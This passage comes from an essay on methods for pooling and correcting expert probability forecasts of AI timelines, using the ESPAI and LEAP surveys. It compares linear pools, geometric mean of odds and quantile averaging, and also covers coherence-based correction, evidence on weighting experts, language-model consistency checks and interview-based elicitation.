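| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ); then p = o / (1 + o) |
| Extremizing | Raise the pooled odds o to a power d greater than 1 before converting to p |
| Quantile averaging | Q(u) = (Q₁(u) + … + Qₙ(u)) / n |

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each year, and quantile averaging averages the years they give for each probability. ESPAI uses the linear pool, which is also the usual choice in other fields, according to work cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

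The linear pool produces a wide curve when experts disagree. If expert i's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the average of the means, the variance of the pool is

average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)².

The first part is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* to divide the variation in LEAP's first three rounds. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. For the public, individual uncertainty made up 37%.

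One of these questions asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, the middle half of the pooled curve ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation. These splits don't separate out the effect of wording. If a question's wording had shifted every panelist's answer by the same amount, the two shares would not have changed.

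### Extreme and distant answers

The rules give similar results when experts roughly agree but diverge when some forecasts are extreme. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The linear pool gives 5.5% for the first pair and 5.05% for the second, so it barely changes when one expert's forecast falls by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. Extremizing these with d = 1.5 gives about 0.6% and 0.1%, and the 0.6% is lower than either forecast in the first pair.

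Which result is best depends on why one expert gave 0.1%. The pooled figure should respond to her answer if she knows something the other expert doesn't, but not if she typed a very small number to mean "no". The second possibility is a serious worry for AI surveys, because the "1 in X" experiment suggests that at least some people choose small probabilities almost arbitrarily.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are worse, because a single one can decide the geometric mean of odds however many other people answered. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and since the method multiplies everyone's odds together, the result is also zero. A single 100% makes the result 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined, whereas the linear pool of those two answers is 50%. The median of a large group barely moves when a few people say 0% or 100%.

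Many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%, and in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are too close to 0% or 100% for a computer to tell the difference. Adamczewski therefore could not use the geometric mean of odds directly. He tried it after capping the extremes, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%, but the result depends heavily on where the limits are. With limits at about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the linear pool, so using the linear pool in this survey is much like treating any probability below 10% as 10% and any above 90% as 90%. He finds that hard to justify when half of the respondents had to name the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

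Quantile averaging has difficulty handling "never". The mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, while the median was 50. Four answers of 100,000,000 years among 875 are enough to produce that mean. The mean is therefore useless here, and the median was the only way Adamczewski could combine the years.

Quantile averaging can also give odd results when every answer is moderate. Suppose one expert is sure that HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, another is sure it will arrive between 2080 and 2100, and each spreads her probability evenly over her range. Averaging the years at each quantile gives a range from 2055 to 2070, with a median of about 2062. Both experts rule out 2062. The pooled forecast is also fairly narrow, with a standard deviation of about 4 years.

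The linear pool keeps both ranges and gives each a 50% chance. Its mean is also about 2062, but its standard deviation is 28 years, and 97% of its variance comes from the disagreement. Its cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2080, so any year in between could serve as its median. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the same contrast with two bell curves, where averaging the probabilities produces two humps and averaging the quantiles produces one hump in between.

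Two people who guess the ox's weight at 1,100 and 1,300 pounds are both judging one quantity by eye, and their errors may well be on opposite sides of it, which would make the middle a good answer. The AI experts may instead hold rival theories, for instance that current methods will be enough or that HLMI needs a discovery nobody has made yet. If one of the theories is true, there is no reason to favor the date halfway between them. The 2023 FAOL answers look more like rival theories. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near 0 and another with probabilities near 1.

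With only two experts, taking the median doesn't avoid the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging years. The median of two numbers is by convention their midpoint, so the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the years is the quantile average. With three experts whose curves don't cross, the median is the middle curve. Adamczewski suspected that taking medians vertically (over probabilities) and horizontally (over years) gives the same answer except in odd cases, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves that it does under certain conditions.

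### Coherent experts with an incoherent summary

Pooling can create an inconsistency that no expert is guilty of. Suppose three experts divide the future into the years up to 2040, the years from 2041 to 2070, and everything else, including the possibility that HLMI never arrives:

| Expert | By 2040 | 2041–2070 | Later or never | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
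| Cara | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each expert's forecast is coherent, but the medians sum to 0.3 when they should sum to 1, because the three outcomes cover every possibility. Anyone who adopted these medians as prices would sell a bookmaker a $1 ticket on each outcome for 10 cents, so the bookmaker would pay 30 cents and be certain to collect $1. The geometric mean of odds, applied to each column separately, gives 0.27 for each outcome, which sums to about 0.81. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, gives one third for each outcome and always sums to 1. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most LEAP questions but use averages for questions with several exclusive outcomes, because the medians may not sum to 1.

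The median of cumulative curves, which Adamczewski uses, does not have this particular fault. The three experts' probabilities for HLMI by 2040 have a median of 0.1. Their probabilities for HLMI by 2070 are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with a median of 0.9. The median curve rises as it should and implies a 0.8 chance that HLMI arrives between 2041 and 2070. But if a survey had asked about those years directly, the median answer would have been 0.1. Readers who found both figures in one report could conclude that the experts had contradicted themselves, when the discrepancy came only from taking medians.

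### Merged events and new evidence

The example also shows why the order of operations matters. Suppose an analyst wants the probability of HLMI by 2070, which combines the first two periods. With the linear pool, she gets 2/3 whether she adds the pooled probabilities for the two periods (1/3 + 1/3) or averages the experts' own totals (0.9, 0.9 and 0.2). With the geometric mean of odds, rescaled so that the three outcomes sum to 1, pooling first also gives 2/3. But if she combines the periods for each expert first, the odds are 9, 9 and 1/4, and the pooled probability is 73%. The second method's result therefore depends on how finely the question divides up the future, which is awkward because the survey's designers choose the divisions.

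An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after experts update on evidence whose strength they agree on. The linear pool doesn't. Suppose one expert gives HLMI by 2040 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Then an AI system succeeds at something that both consider four times as likely if HLMI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Each should multiply their odds by four, which takes the first expert from odds of 1/9 to 4/9, or 31%, and the second from even odds to 4, or 80%. The linear pool of these updated forecasts is 55%. Pooling the original forecasts gives 30%, and multiplying those odds by four gives 63%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57% both ways.

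If there are at least three possible outcomes and some mild conditions hold, no rule passes both tests unless it copies one expert and ignores the rest. The choice between the tests matters in practice. Someone who updates the 2023 average for three years of news will generally get a different date than a new survey would give, even if every respondent interpreted the news the same way.

### Tests on resolved questions

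Since logic does not settle the matter, researchers have also compared the rules on questions with known answers. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Their rule, an extremized geometric mean of odds, beat several widely used alternatives. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean or median of the probabilities. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, first corrected each person's answers for over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log odds. This lowered the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging.

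Extremizing helps when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each learns a separate fact that raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of 4. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds to get 16, or about 94%. The linear pool and the geometric mean both stay at 80%, while extremizing with d = 2 gives the same 94%. If the two people had learned the same fact, 80% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, when forecasters have unequal amounts of information, moving an average closely related to the geometric mean of odds slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

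A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The differences between rules were small:

| Rule | Brier score, all forecasts equal | Brier score, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with d = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

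Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved every aggregation rule by more than switching rules did. Extremizing made almost no difference to the Brier score, but did worse than the plain geometric mean on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The main evidence on averaging whole curves comes from economics. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. The two methods always produce curves with the same mean, but quantile averaging always produces the narrower one. Quantile averaging was also more accurate in this test, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

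A narrower curve is not always better. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that the linear pool is too wide when each expert's uncertainty is about right, but quantile averaging can be too narrow when experts are overconfident. The paper treats the choice as an empirical question and proposes averaging at an angle between vertical (the linear pool) and horizontal (quantile averaging). For AI timelines, nobody knows whether experts' curves are too narrow or too wide.

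None of this is strong evidence about dates decades away. Tournament questions usually close within months, and forecasters can revise their answers as news comes in, which is why recent forecasts are so valuable. Most ESPAI respondents answer once, about an event that may be 50 years off. The best exponent for extremizing is estimated from past results, and there are almost none for HLMI forecasts. AI researchers also read many of the same papers, so much of their evidence overlaps. Professional forecasts of next year's economic growth typically differ by a percentage point or two, which is a much smaller disagreement than one between 2035 and 2090 for HLMI.

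The tests also don't measure whether averaging across different wordings, the step that matters most here, brings a forecast closer to the truth or to what people believe. They pool different people's answers to the same question.

### Errors that do not cancel

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups give different averages, and the difference has gone the same way in every survey that tested it. If wording added only random noise, the two averages would be nearly the same in a survey as large as ESPAI. Adding respondents would not close the 17-year gap between formats. Surveying 10,000 people in a single format would only reduce the random error in the average to about 0.2 years.

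Averaging the two formats removes the bias only if their biases are equal and opposite. The midpoint's error is half the sum of the two biases, but the survey shows only their difference, which is 17 years. The data would be the same in each of the following cases. If the fixed-probabilities format gives dates 8.5 years too early and the fixed-years format gives dates 8.5 years too late, the midpoint is exactly right. If the fixed-probabilities format is accurate and the fixed-years format is 17 years too late, the midpoint is 8.5 years too late. If they are 10 and 27 years too late, the midpoint is 18.5 years too late.

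The average also depends on which wordings the designers included and how many people received each. ESPAI's even split between the formats is a good design for comparing them, but it isn't an estimate of how much to trust each. Changing the proportions could put the combined wait for HLMI anywhere between 17 and 34 years. Adamczewski's equal weighting of tasks and occupations is a similar choice. If a future survey added a third wording that produced even later dates, the merged date would become later even if no researcher had changed her mind. A survey team can't sample wordings at random the way it samples people from a list of conference authors, because there is no list of all the reasonable ways to ask about HLMI.

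Adamczewski anticipates part of this objection, acknowledging that "purists" might call expert opinion undefined or unstable because it depends so much on wording. But he points out that anyone who refuses on these grounds to merge tasks with occupations should also refuse to merge the two formats, which ESPAI has always merged. He would publish the separate results too, but thinks some merging is necessary for the survey to be useful. This is a fair criticism of the existing practice, although one could equally respond by keeping everything separate.

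Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages. Averaging is still mathematically better than picking a format at random, so it is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about which wording distorts answers more. Someone with evidence about this should give the better wording more weight, and use it alone if the evidence is strong enough.

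## The view that inconsistent answers should be corrected mathematically

Averaging ignores whether an expert's answers contradict each other, and some decision theorists and psychologists think this wastes information. If two of her answers can't both be right, an analyst can find another pair that will score better whatever happens. The distance between the two pairs may also indicate how far to trust her. The method doesn't require a record of her past forecasts, which is an advantage when the event is as distant as HLMI.

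### A guaranteed improvement

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains de Finetti's two definitions of coherence. Under the betting definition, a person is coherent if they can't be led into bets that are certain to lose them money overall. Under the other, a set of forecasts is coherent if no rival set has a lower total Brier score in every possible outcome.

De Finetti showed that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, and that this is never true of a coherent set. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the same for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the absolute error is not, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects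 an error of 0.48 if she reports 60% and 0.47 if she reports 65%.

For example, suppose an expert gives HLMI a 0.5 probability of arriving by 2040 and FAOL a 0.1 probability. If HLMI implies FAOL, FAOL must be at least as probable, so these answers are incoherent. Her forecast is the point (0.5, 0.1) on a graph with HLMI on the horizontal axis and FAOL on the vertical axis. Three outcomes are possible: neither arrives (0, 0), only FAOL arrives (0, 1), or both arrive (1, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points in the triangle with these corners. Her point lies outside it, and the nearest coherent forecast is (0.3, 0.3), on the edge where the two probabilities are equal.

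| Outcome by 2040 | Total score before, at (0.5, 0.1) | Total score after, at (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Only FAOL arrives | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| Both arrive | 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The correction works because the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that represents what happened. Moving from an outside point to the nearest point of the triangle brings the forecast closer to every corner. If f is the original forecast, g the corrected one and v the corner, Pythagoras's theorem gives

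|v − f|² ≥ |v − g|² + |g − f|².

The score therefore improves by at least the squared length of the move, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The improvement is exactly 0.08 when neither or both arrive, because those corners lie on the same edge as the corrected point. Predd and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, with a different measure of distance for each scoring rule.

The guarantee covers only the total score. If both HLMI and FAOL arrive, the score for HLMI gets worse, from 0.25 to 0.49, and the larger improvement for FAOL makes up for it. A policymaker who only wants to know about HLMI therefore can't be sure the correction helps.

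Any shared probability from 0.28 to 0.36 beats the original answers in all three outcomes, so the theorem doesn't single out 0.3. The nearest point also depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, it is 0.25 for both events, found by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The two rules differ more when one of the answers is tiny. If the expert had given FAOL a probability of 0.0001, the Brier correction would be about 0.25 for both events, and the logarithmic one about 0.01.

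When two questions are about the same event, the Brier correction is the average of the two answers. Ruth gave HLMI by 2045 a 50% chance in one format and 30% in the other, so her corrected answer would be 40%. Correction and averaging differ when one event implies the other but not vice versa. An expert who gives HLMI a probability of 0.1 and FAOL 0.5 is coherent, so correction doesn't change her answers, whereas merging the two measures, as Adamczewski does, would average them.

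### Panels whose members answer different questions

The same idea works for a whole panel. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, consider experts who judge different but overlapping sets of events, some of them logical combinations of others. Even if each expert is coherent, their judgements taken together probably aren't. Osherson and Vardi look for the coherent set of probabilities that best represents the panel. In the version that later researchers use, this is the set q that minimises

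Σ wᵢ (pᵢⱼ − qⱼ)²,

where pᵢⱼ is expert i's probability for event j, wᵢ is her weight, and the sum runs over all the answers that the experts gave.

Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, point out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. The formula above requires neither, since a missing answer adds nothing to the sum. Suppose one expert says only that HLMI has a 0.5 chance by 2040, another says only that FAOL has a 0.1 chance, and a third gives HLMI 0.2 and FAOL 0.3. Each expert is coherent, but the averages are 0.35 for HLMI and 0.2 for FAOL, which is incoherent. With equal weights, the nearest coherent answer is 0.275 for both.

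Finding the exact correction gets harder as the number of events grows, because 20 yes-or-no events can combine in more than a million ways. Faster methods enforce coherence on one small group of related events at a time, repeating until the estimates settle. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson (2011) added weights for each judge's likely credibility. They tested their algorithm on nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighted correction was significantly more accurate than unweighted correction and took about as long to compute.

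An analyst could apply the panel method to the published ESPAI results. In the 2023 survey, the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is just over 50%. If HLMI implies FAOL and the two curves get equal weight, the nearest coherent answer is about 35% for both. Giving each respondent equal weight would make it about 41%, because 1,714 people answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL. The result therefore depends partly on how many people the designers assigned to each question, as it does with averaging.

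It can also matter whether the analyst corrects each expert's answers before or after combining them. Pettigrew, in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), examines when the two orders give different results, and when either gives a different result from correcting and combining in one step. Suppose one expert gives HLMI 0.5 and FAOL 0.1, and another gives HLMI 0.1 and FAOL 0.5. Only the first expert is incoherent. Correcting first changes that expert's answers to 0.3 and 0.3, and the average is then 0.2 for HLMI and 0.4 for FAOL. Averaging first gives 0.3 for both, which is already coherent, so the first expert's answers are never corrected. Neither result is more accurate than the other in every outcome. An analyst who regards incoherence as information about a particular expert has reason to correct first.

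Pettigrew later argued in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (2022) that four proposals for pooling the opinions of people who judge different propositions all fail. Researchers agree less about this problem than about the simpler one in which everyone answers the same questions.

### Giving coherent experts more weight

The distance between an expert's answers and the nearest coherent ones gives a measure of her incoherence,

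ι = √Σ(pⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where the p's are her answers and the y's are the corrected ones. A common way to turn this into a weight is ω = e^(−βι), in which a larger β penalises incoherence more. The expert who gave HLMI 0.5 and FAOL 0.1 has an ι of √0.08, or about 0.28. With β = 5, she would get 24% of the weight of a perfectly coherent colleague.

Correcting inconsistent answers mathematically makes sense only if coherent people tend to be more accurate, and earlier studies mostly found no such link. In one, the correlation was close to zero among professional economists who judged probabilities about prostate cancer and medical tests. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, ran a more powerful test with 82 poker novices and amateurs and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often certain three-card combinations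 would come up in 1,000 deals, and did the same for coloured balls drawn from an urn. Each set of three estimates should have summed to 1,000.

A perfectly accurate set of estimates is also coherent, so measuring accuracy and coherence on the same answers would produce a correlation automatically. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by comparing coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. They made 30 such comparisons for each group. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 comparisons for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and none were significantly negative. They argue that the link was probably present in earlier studies too, but was too weak for those studies to detect.

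Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported that correcting people's answers and then weighting them by coherence improved on simple averaging by up to 30%. Their 58 participants were psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

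Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They corrected everyone's answers before weighting them, so that any remaining gain would come from the weights. At best, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. In a second set of data, in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, the best reduction was 38.0%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula, β and group size, so an analyst who had to choose a combination in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

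Weighting worked better when the four statements on a topic were far apart in the questionnaire. When they were next to each other, students could make their numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon. With 59 other topics in between, few would remember their earlier answers, and those who stayed coherent were more often the ones who knew that it was Armstrong. Coherence on the other 59 topics did little to predict whether a student was right on this one.

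This is a problem for forecasts of HLMI, because no AI researcher knows its date in the way that some students knew about Armstrong. Those students gave probabilities near 0 and 1, which were easily coherent. Coherence might still identify people who have thought carefully about HLMI, but it would also favour people with a simple and mistaken theory. In the turtle data, four people answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent, and in large groups their answers worsened the averages that weighted coherence heavily.

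### The intelligence analysts

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested these methods on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read how common each of four tribes was in a region and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. They then gave the probability that a detained man with certain characteristics belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but on average they summed to 1.77 among analysts who used a structured technique that intelligence agencies recommend, and to 1.54 among those who didn't.

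Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance from the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives when the characteristics are treated as independent within each tribe, which are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The analysts' answers were off by 23 percentage points on average. Correcting them to sum to 100% cut the error to 15 points, and averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Giving more coherent analysts more weight in the average was slightly less accurate than weighting all analysts equally.

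The improvement is large, but much of it has little to do with the analysts' knowledge. When the researchers corrected sets of random numbers, the error fell by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 0.135, less than the typical analyst after correction. Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, since larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately and larger groups of random answers did not.

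A later experiment, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), also found large gains from correcting and averaging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes that experiment's participants as "mock analysts", so the evidence from working analysts comes from the 50 in the earlier study.

### Consistency checks on language models

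Coherence is easier to study in language models than in people because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions, each in a separate session. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks for coherence. One tests whether the model's probabilities that an event will and won't happen sum to 1. Another tests whether its probability of A, multiplied by its probability of B given A, equals its probability of both.

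The researchers measure a violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the model's answers if the model acted as a market that adjusts its prices after each trade. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite allow a guaranteed profit of about 1 cent in a market with a $1 subsidy, and the researchers count that much or more as a failure. By this measure, the expert who gave HLMI 0.5 and FAOL 0.1 would lose about 22 cents.

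The models were all from 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models among them, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. Models with more violations tended to have worse Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. On 242 questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.62 for all checks combined and 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities. On questions generated from news articles, these correlations were 0.49 and 0.71, but the correlation for the check on opposites was −0.36, so models that were more consistent on that check tended to do worse.

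Some of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency measure was only somewhat more informative than this exam, which was unrelated to forecasting. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

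They then tried using consistency to improve the forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question, asked it some logically related questions, and replaced its first answer with one corrected for consistency. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

This result is compatible with de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees a better total score across the related questions. The program kept only the corrected answer to the original question, and that answer can get worse, as the HLMI answer did when both events arrived. A model can also pass several of the checks by assigning 50% to every question. Consistency is therefore more useful as a way to compare forecasters who haven't been trying to achieve it than as a target.

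### When the correction is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the analyst is right that HLMI cannot arrive without FAOL. Suppose it can, perhaps because some occupations involve more than a collection of tasks. Then a fourth outcome is possible, in which only HLMI arrives. In that case, the expert's original answers would score 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 and the corrected ones 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the correction would more than double her penalty.

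An expert who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and FAOL a 10% chance is coherent if she thinks there is at least a 40% chance that HLMI will arrive by then without FAOL. That would be an unusual view, but her two answers alone don't rule it out. Grace and colleagues themselves call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, so an analyst who imposes the link on every respondent settles a disputed question for them. The link is weaker still in ESPAI, where respondents are asked to assume no major disruption to science only in the HLMI question.

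Even when the logic is right, the nearest coherent answer may not be what the expert meant. Some ESPAI respondents gave lower probabilities for later years, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. The nearest set that doesn't fall is 33% for all three years. But if the respondents were splitting their probability among separate periods, they meant 50%, 80% and 100%. The 33% answers would then be a poor account of what they believed, even though they are certain to score better than the originals.

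Correction also doesn't remove errors that the answers share, so a corrected forecast can still be badly wrong. When the two question formats give conflicting answers, correction takes the midpoint and is as vulnerable to bias as averaging is.

### A survey that would make correction possible

The existing ESPAI data offer very little to correct in any one person's answers, because each respondent saw one format and one of the two measures. A survey designed for this method would ask some respondents for the probabilities of both HLMI and FAOL, by the same years and on the same assumptions about war and scientific disruption. It would put unrelated questions between them, since Collins and colleagues found coherence more informative when related questions were far apart. To compare formats, it could ask for the year of a 50% chance and then, much later, for the probability by that same year.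 Other respondents would still get only one version, to show whether answering both changes people's answers.

The survey would also have to ask about the link itself, by asking for the chance that HLMI will have arrived by 2040 and FAOL will not. The probability of HLMI can't exceed the probability of FAOL plus this chance. If the expert who gave 0.5 for HLMI and 0.1 for FAOL answers 0.4, she is coherent and needs no correction. If she answers 0.05, her probability for HLMI is 0.35 above the limit. The nearest coherent set changes all three answers by the same amount, giving about 0.38 for HLMI, 0.22 for FAOL and 0.17 for HLMI without FAOL. This method uses the expert's view of the link instead of the analyst's, although an expert who hasn't thought about the link may not have a steady answer to that question either.

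To decide whether coherent respondents deserve more weight, the researchers would need to ask some questions about AI that resolve within a year or two and are logically linked in the same way. Once those questions resolved, they could compare the accuracy of forecasts combined with coherence weights and with equal weights. Equal weights did as well or better among the intelligence analysts, so they are the safer choice until someone runs that comparison.

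## The view that careful elicitation yields usable judgements

Averaging and correction begin after the experts have finished answering, so if two of Ruth's answers conflict, an analyst can only guess which one she would keep. An interviewer could ask her. Decision analysts have interviewed climate scientists, engineers and volcanologists this way for decades. They think much of the inconsistency in experts' answers comes from asking hard questions and accepting quick replies.

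M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many expert elicitations, reviews the practice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He had earlier led a report on scientific uncertainty for the US government's Climate Change Science Program. According to that report, a good set of questions on a complex subject takes many months to develop. Most of the detailed climate studies used long face-to-face interviews, typically in the expert's own office, where the expert could look things up or ask colleagues to run an analysis. ESPAI respondents fill in a questionnaire with nobody there to notice if they misread it.

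EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, gives the expense of interviews as the main weakness of formal elicitation. If each interview took half a day, one interviewer would need more than five working years to see all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, so a careful study has to rely on far fewer people.

### An interview step by step

The interviewer and the expert first agree on what they are estimating. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan uses the example of a colleague who often drives to the airport at midday. The two agree that the estimate covers only the drive, in normal traffic, with no ice storm or presidential motorcade. With Ruth, the interviewer would ask whether "every task" includes physical work, and whether she is imagining machines that could exist or machines that employers have bought. According to the CCSP report, differences in how experts interpret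 a question can create as much uncertainty as the elicitation method, or more. This fits the 2023 ESPAI, where the gap between tasks and occupations was much larger than the gap between formats. The report adds that pilot tests and careful interviewing can remove most of the uncertainty caused by differing interpretations.

Next, the expert goes through the evidence. Morgan often has the expert sort cards, each naming one factor, first by how strongly the factor affects the outcome and then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. Ruth might think computing power matters most to the date of HLMI but be much less sure about whether robots will learn manual work. Morgan also brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out a result that conflicts with the expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often,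 the expert knows about it and explains why it deserves little weight.

The interviewer then asks for the extremes before the middle, because people who start from a best guess tend to adjust too little when they move away from it. Morgan's colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes for the drive. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. He expects to be challenged on the minimum too, so he calculates 25 to 30 minutes from the distance and his usual speed. Morgan then asks for probabilities for particular times, and the colleague gives a 98% chance of taking less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance of taking more than 40. Morgan asks further questions to fill in the curve and asks for the best estimate last.

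These later questions have the same form as ESPAI's fixed-years format, but the expert answers them after thinking hard about early and late arrivals. If Ruth says HLMI can't arrive before 2032, the interviewer asks her to explain how it could have arrived by 2030. If she can, she should consider an earlier bound. The latest date is harder to handle than in Morgan's example of drivers who eventually reach the airport, because HLMI may never come. Ruth would therefore also have to give a probability for "never".

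Pushing experts to widen their ranges matters because the ranges are usually too narrow, even in mature sciences. Morgan notes that for over two decades the error ranges on physicists' recommended value for the speed of light excluded the best value we have now. Some interviewers try to prevent overconfidence by first giving experts general-knowledge quizzes that show how often people's ranges miss the truth. The CCSP report says this training has little effect, if any, but that asking experts how the true value could lie beyond their stated extreme can work quite well.

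Finally, the interviewer repeats some questions in another form. Suppose Ruth has given a 30% chance of HLMI by 2045. An hour later, the interviewer asks for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived, and she says 2045. The interviewer shows her both answers and asks whether she would rather get $100 if HLMI arrives by 2045 or $100 if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the coin, her probability for 2045 is below 50%, so her 50% year must be later. She might keep the 30% and move the year to 2055. Mathematical correction would have changed her probability for 2045 to 40%, a figure she never gave.

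### Whether interviews remove inconsistency

Some evidence suggests that experts become more consistent when they review their judgements. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* compares judgements about environmental risks in New Zealand bays before and after group workshops. The experts became more consistent, and their ranges widened. People may also become more consistent by answering similar questions a second time, so the workshops may not explain all of the improvement.

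In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, experts on post-traumatic stress in children with burns used software that drew a curve from their answers. Three changed their answers in response to the curve. Another said they had "a lot of uncertainty" but still gave a rather narrow 99% range, from 27.2 to 41.7, for the average starting level of symptoms. The researchers note that they could not check whether a curve matched what an expert believed.

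The detailed rules have less support than their widespread use suggests. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options and ran its own experiments. It found a lack of evidence for the usual recommendations on almost every study design choice.

An interview can also make an expert's answers consistent without removing the original bias. If Ruth begins with one format, she may treat her first answer as her real opinion and adjust her other answers to fit. She may also pick up on which answer the interviewer expects. A direct test would randomly assign AI researchers to begin with fixed years or fixed probabilities, then interview all of them until each person's answers agreed. If both groups ended up with similar dates, the interviews would have removed the framing effect. If the fixed-years group still gave later dates, the framing effect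 would remain even though each researcher's answers were consistent.

### Why Morgan avoids combining experts

Morgan looks for experts who represent every major school of thought, rather than sampling conference authors as some surveys do, because one unusual expert may be right and the rest wrong. The proportion of his experts who hold a view is therefore weak evidence of how common it is in the field, and it is unclear what an average of their answers would mean as a poll.

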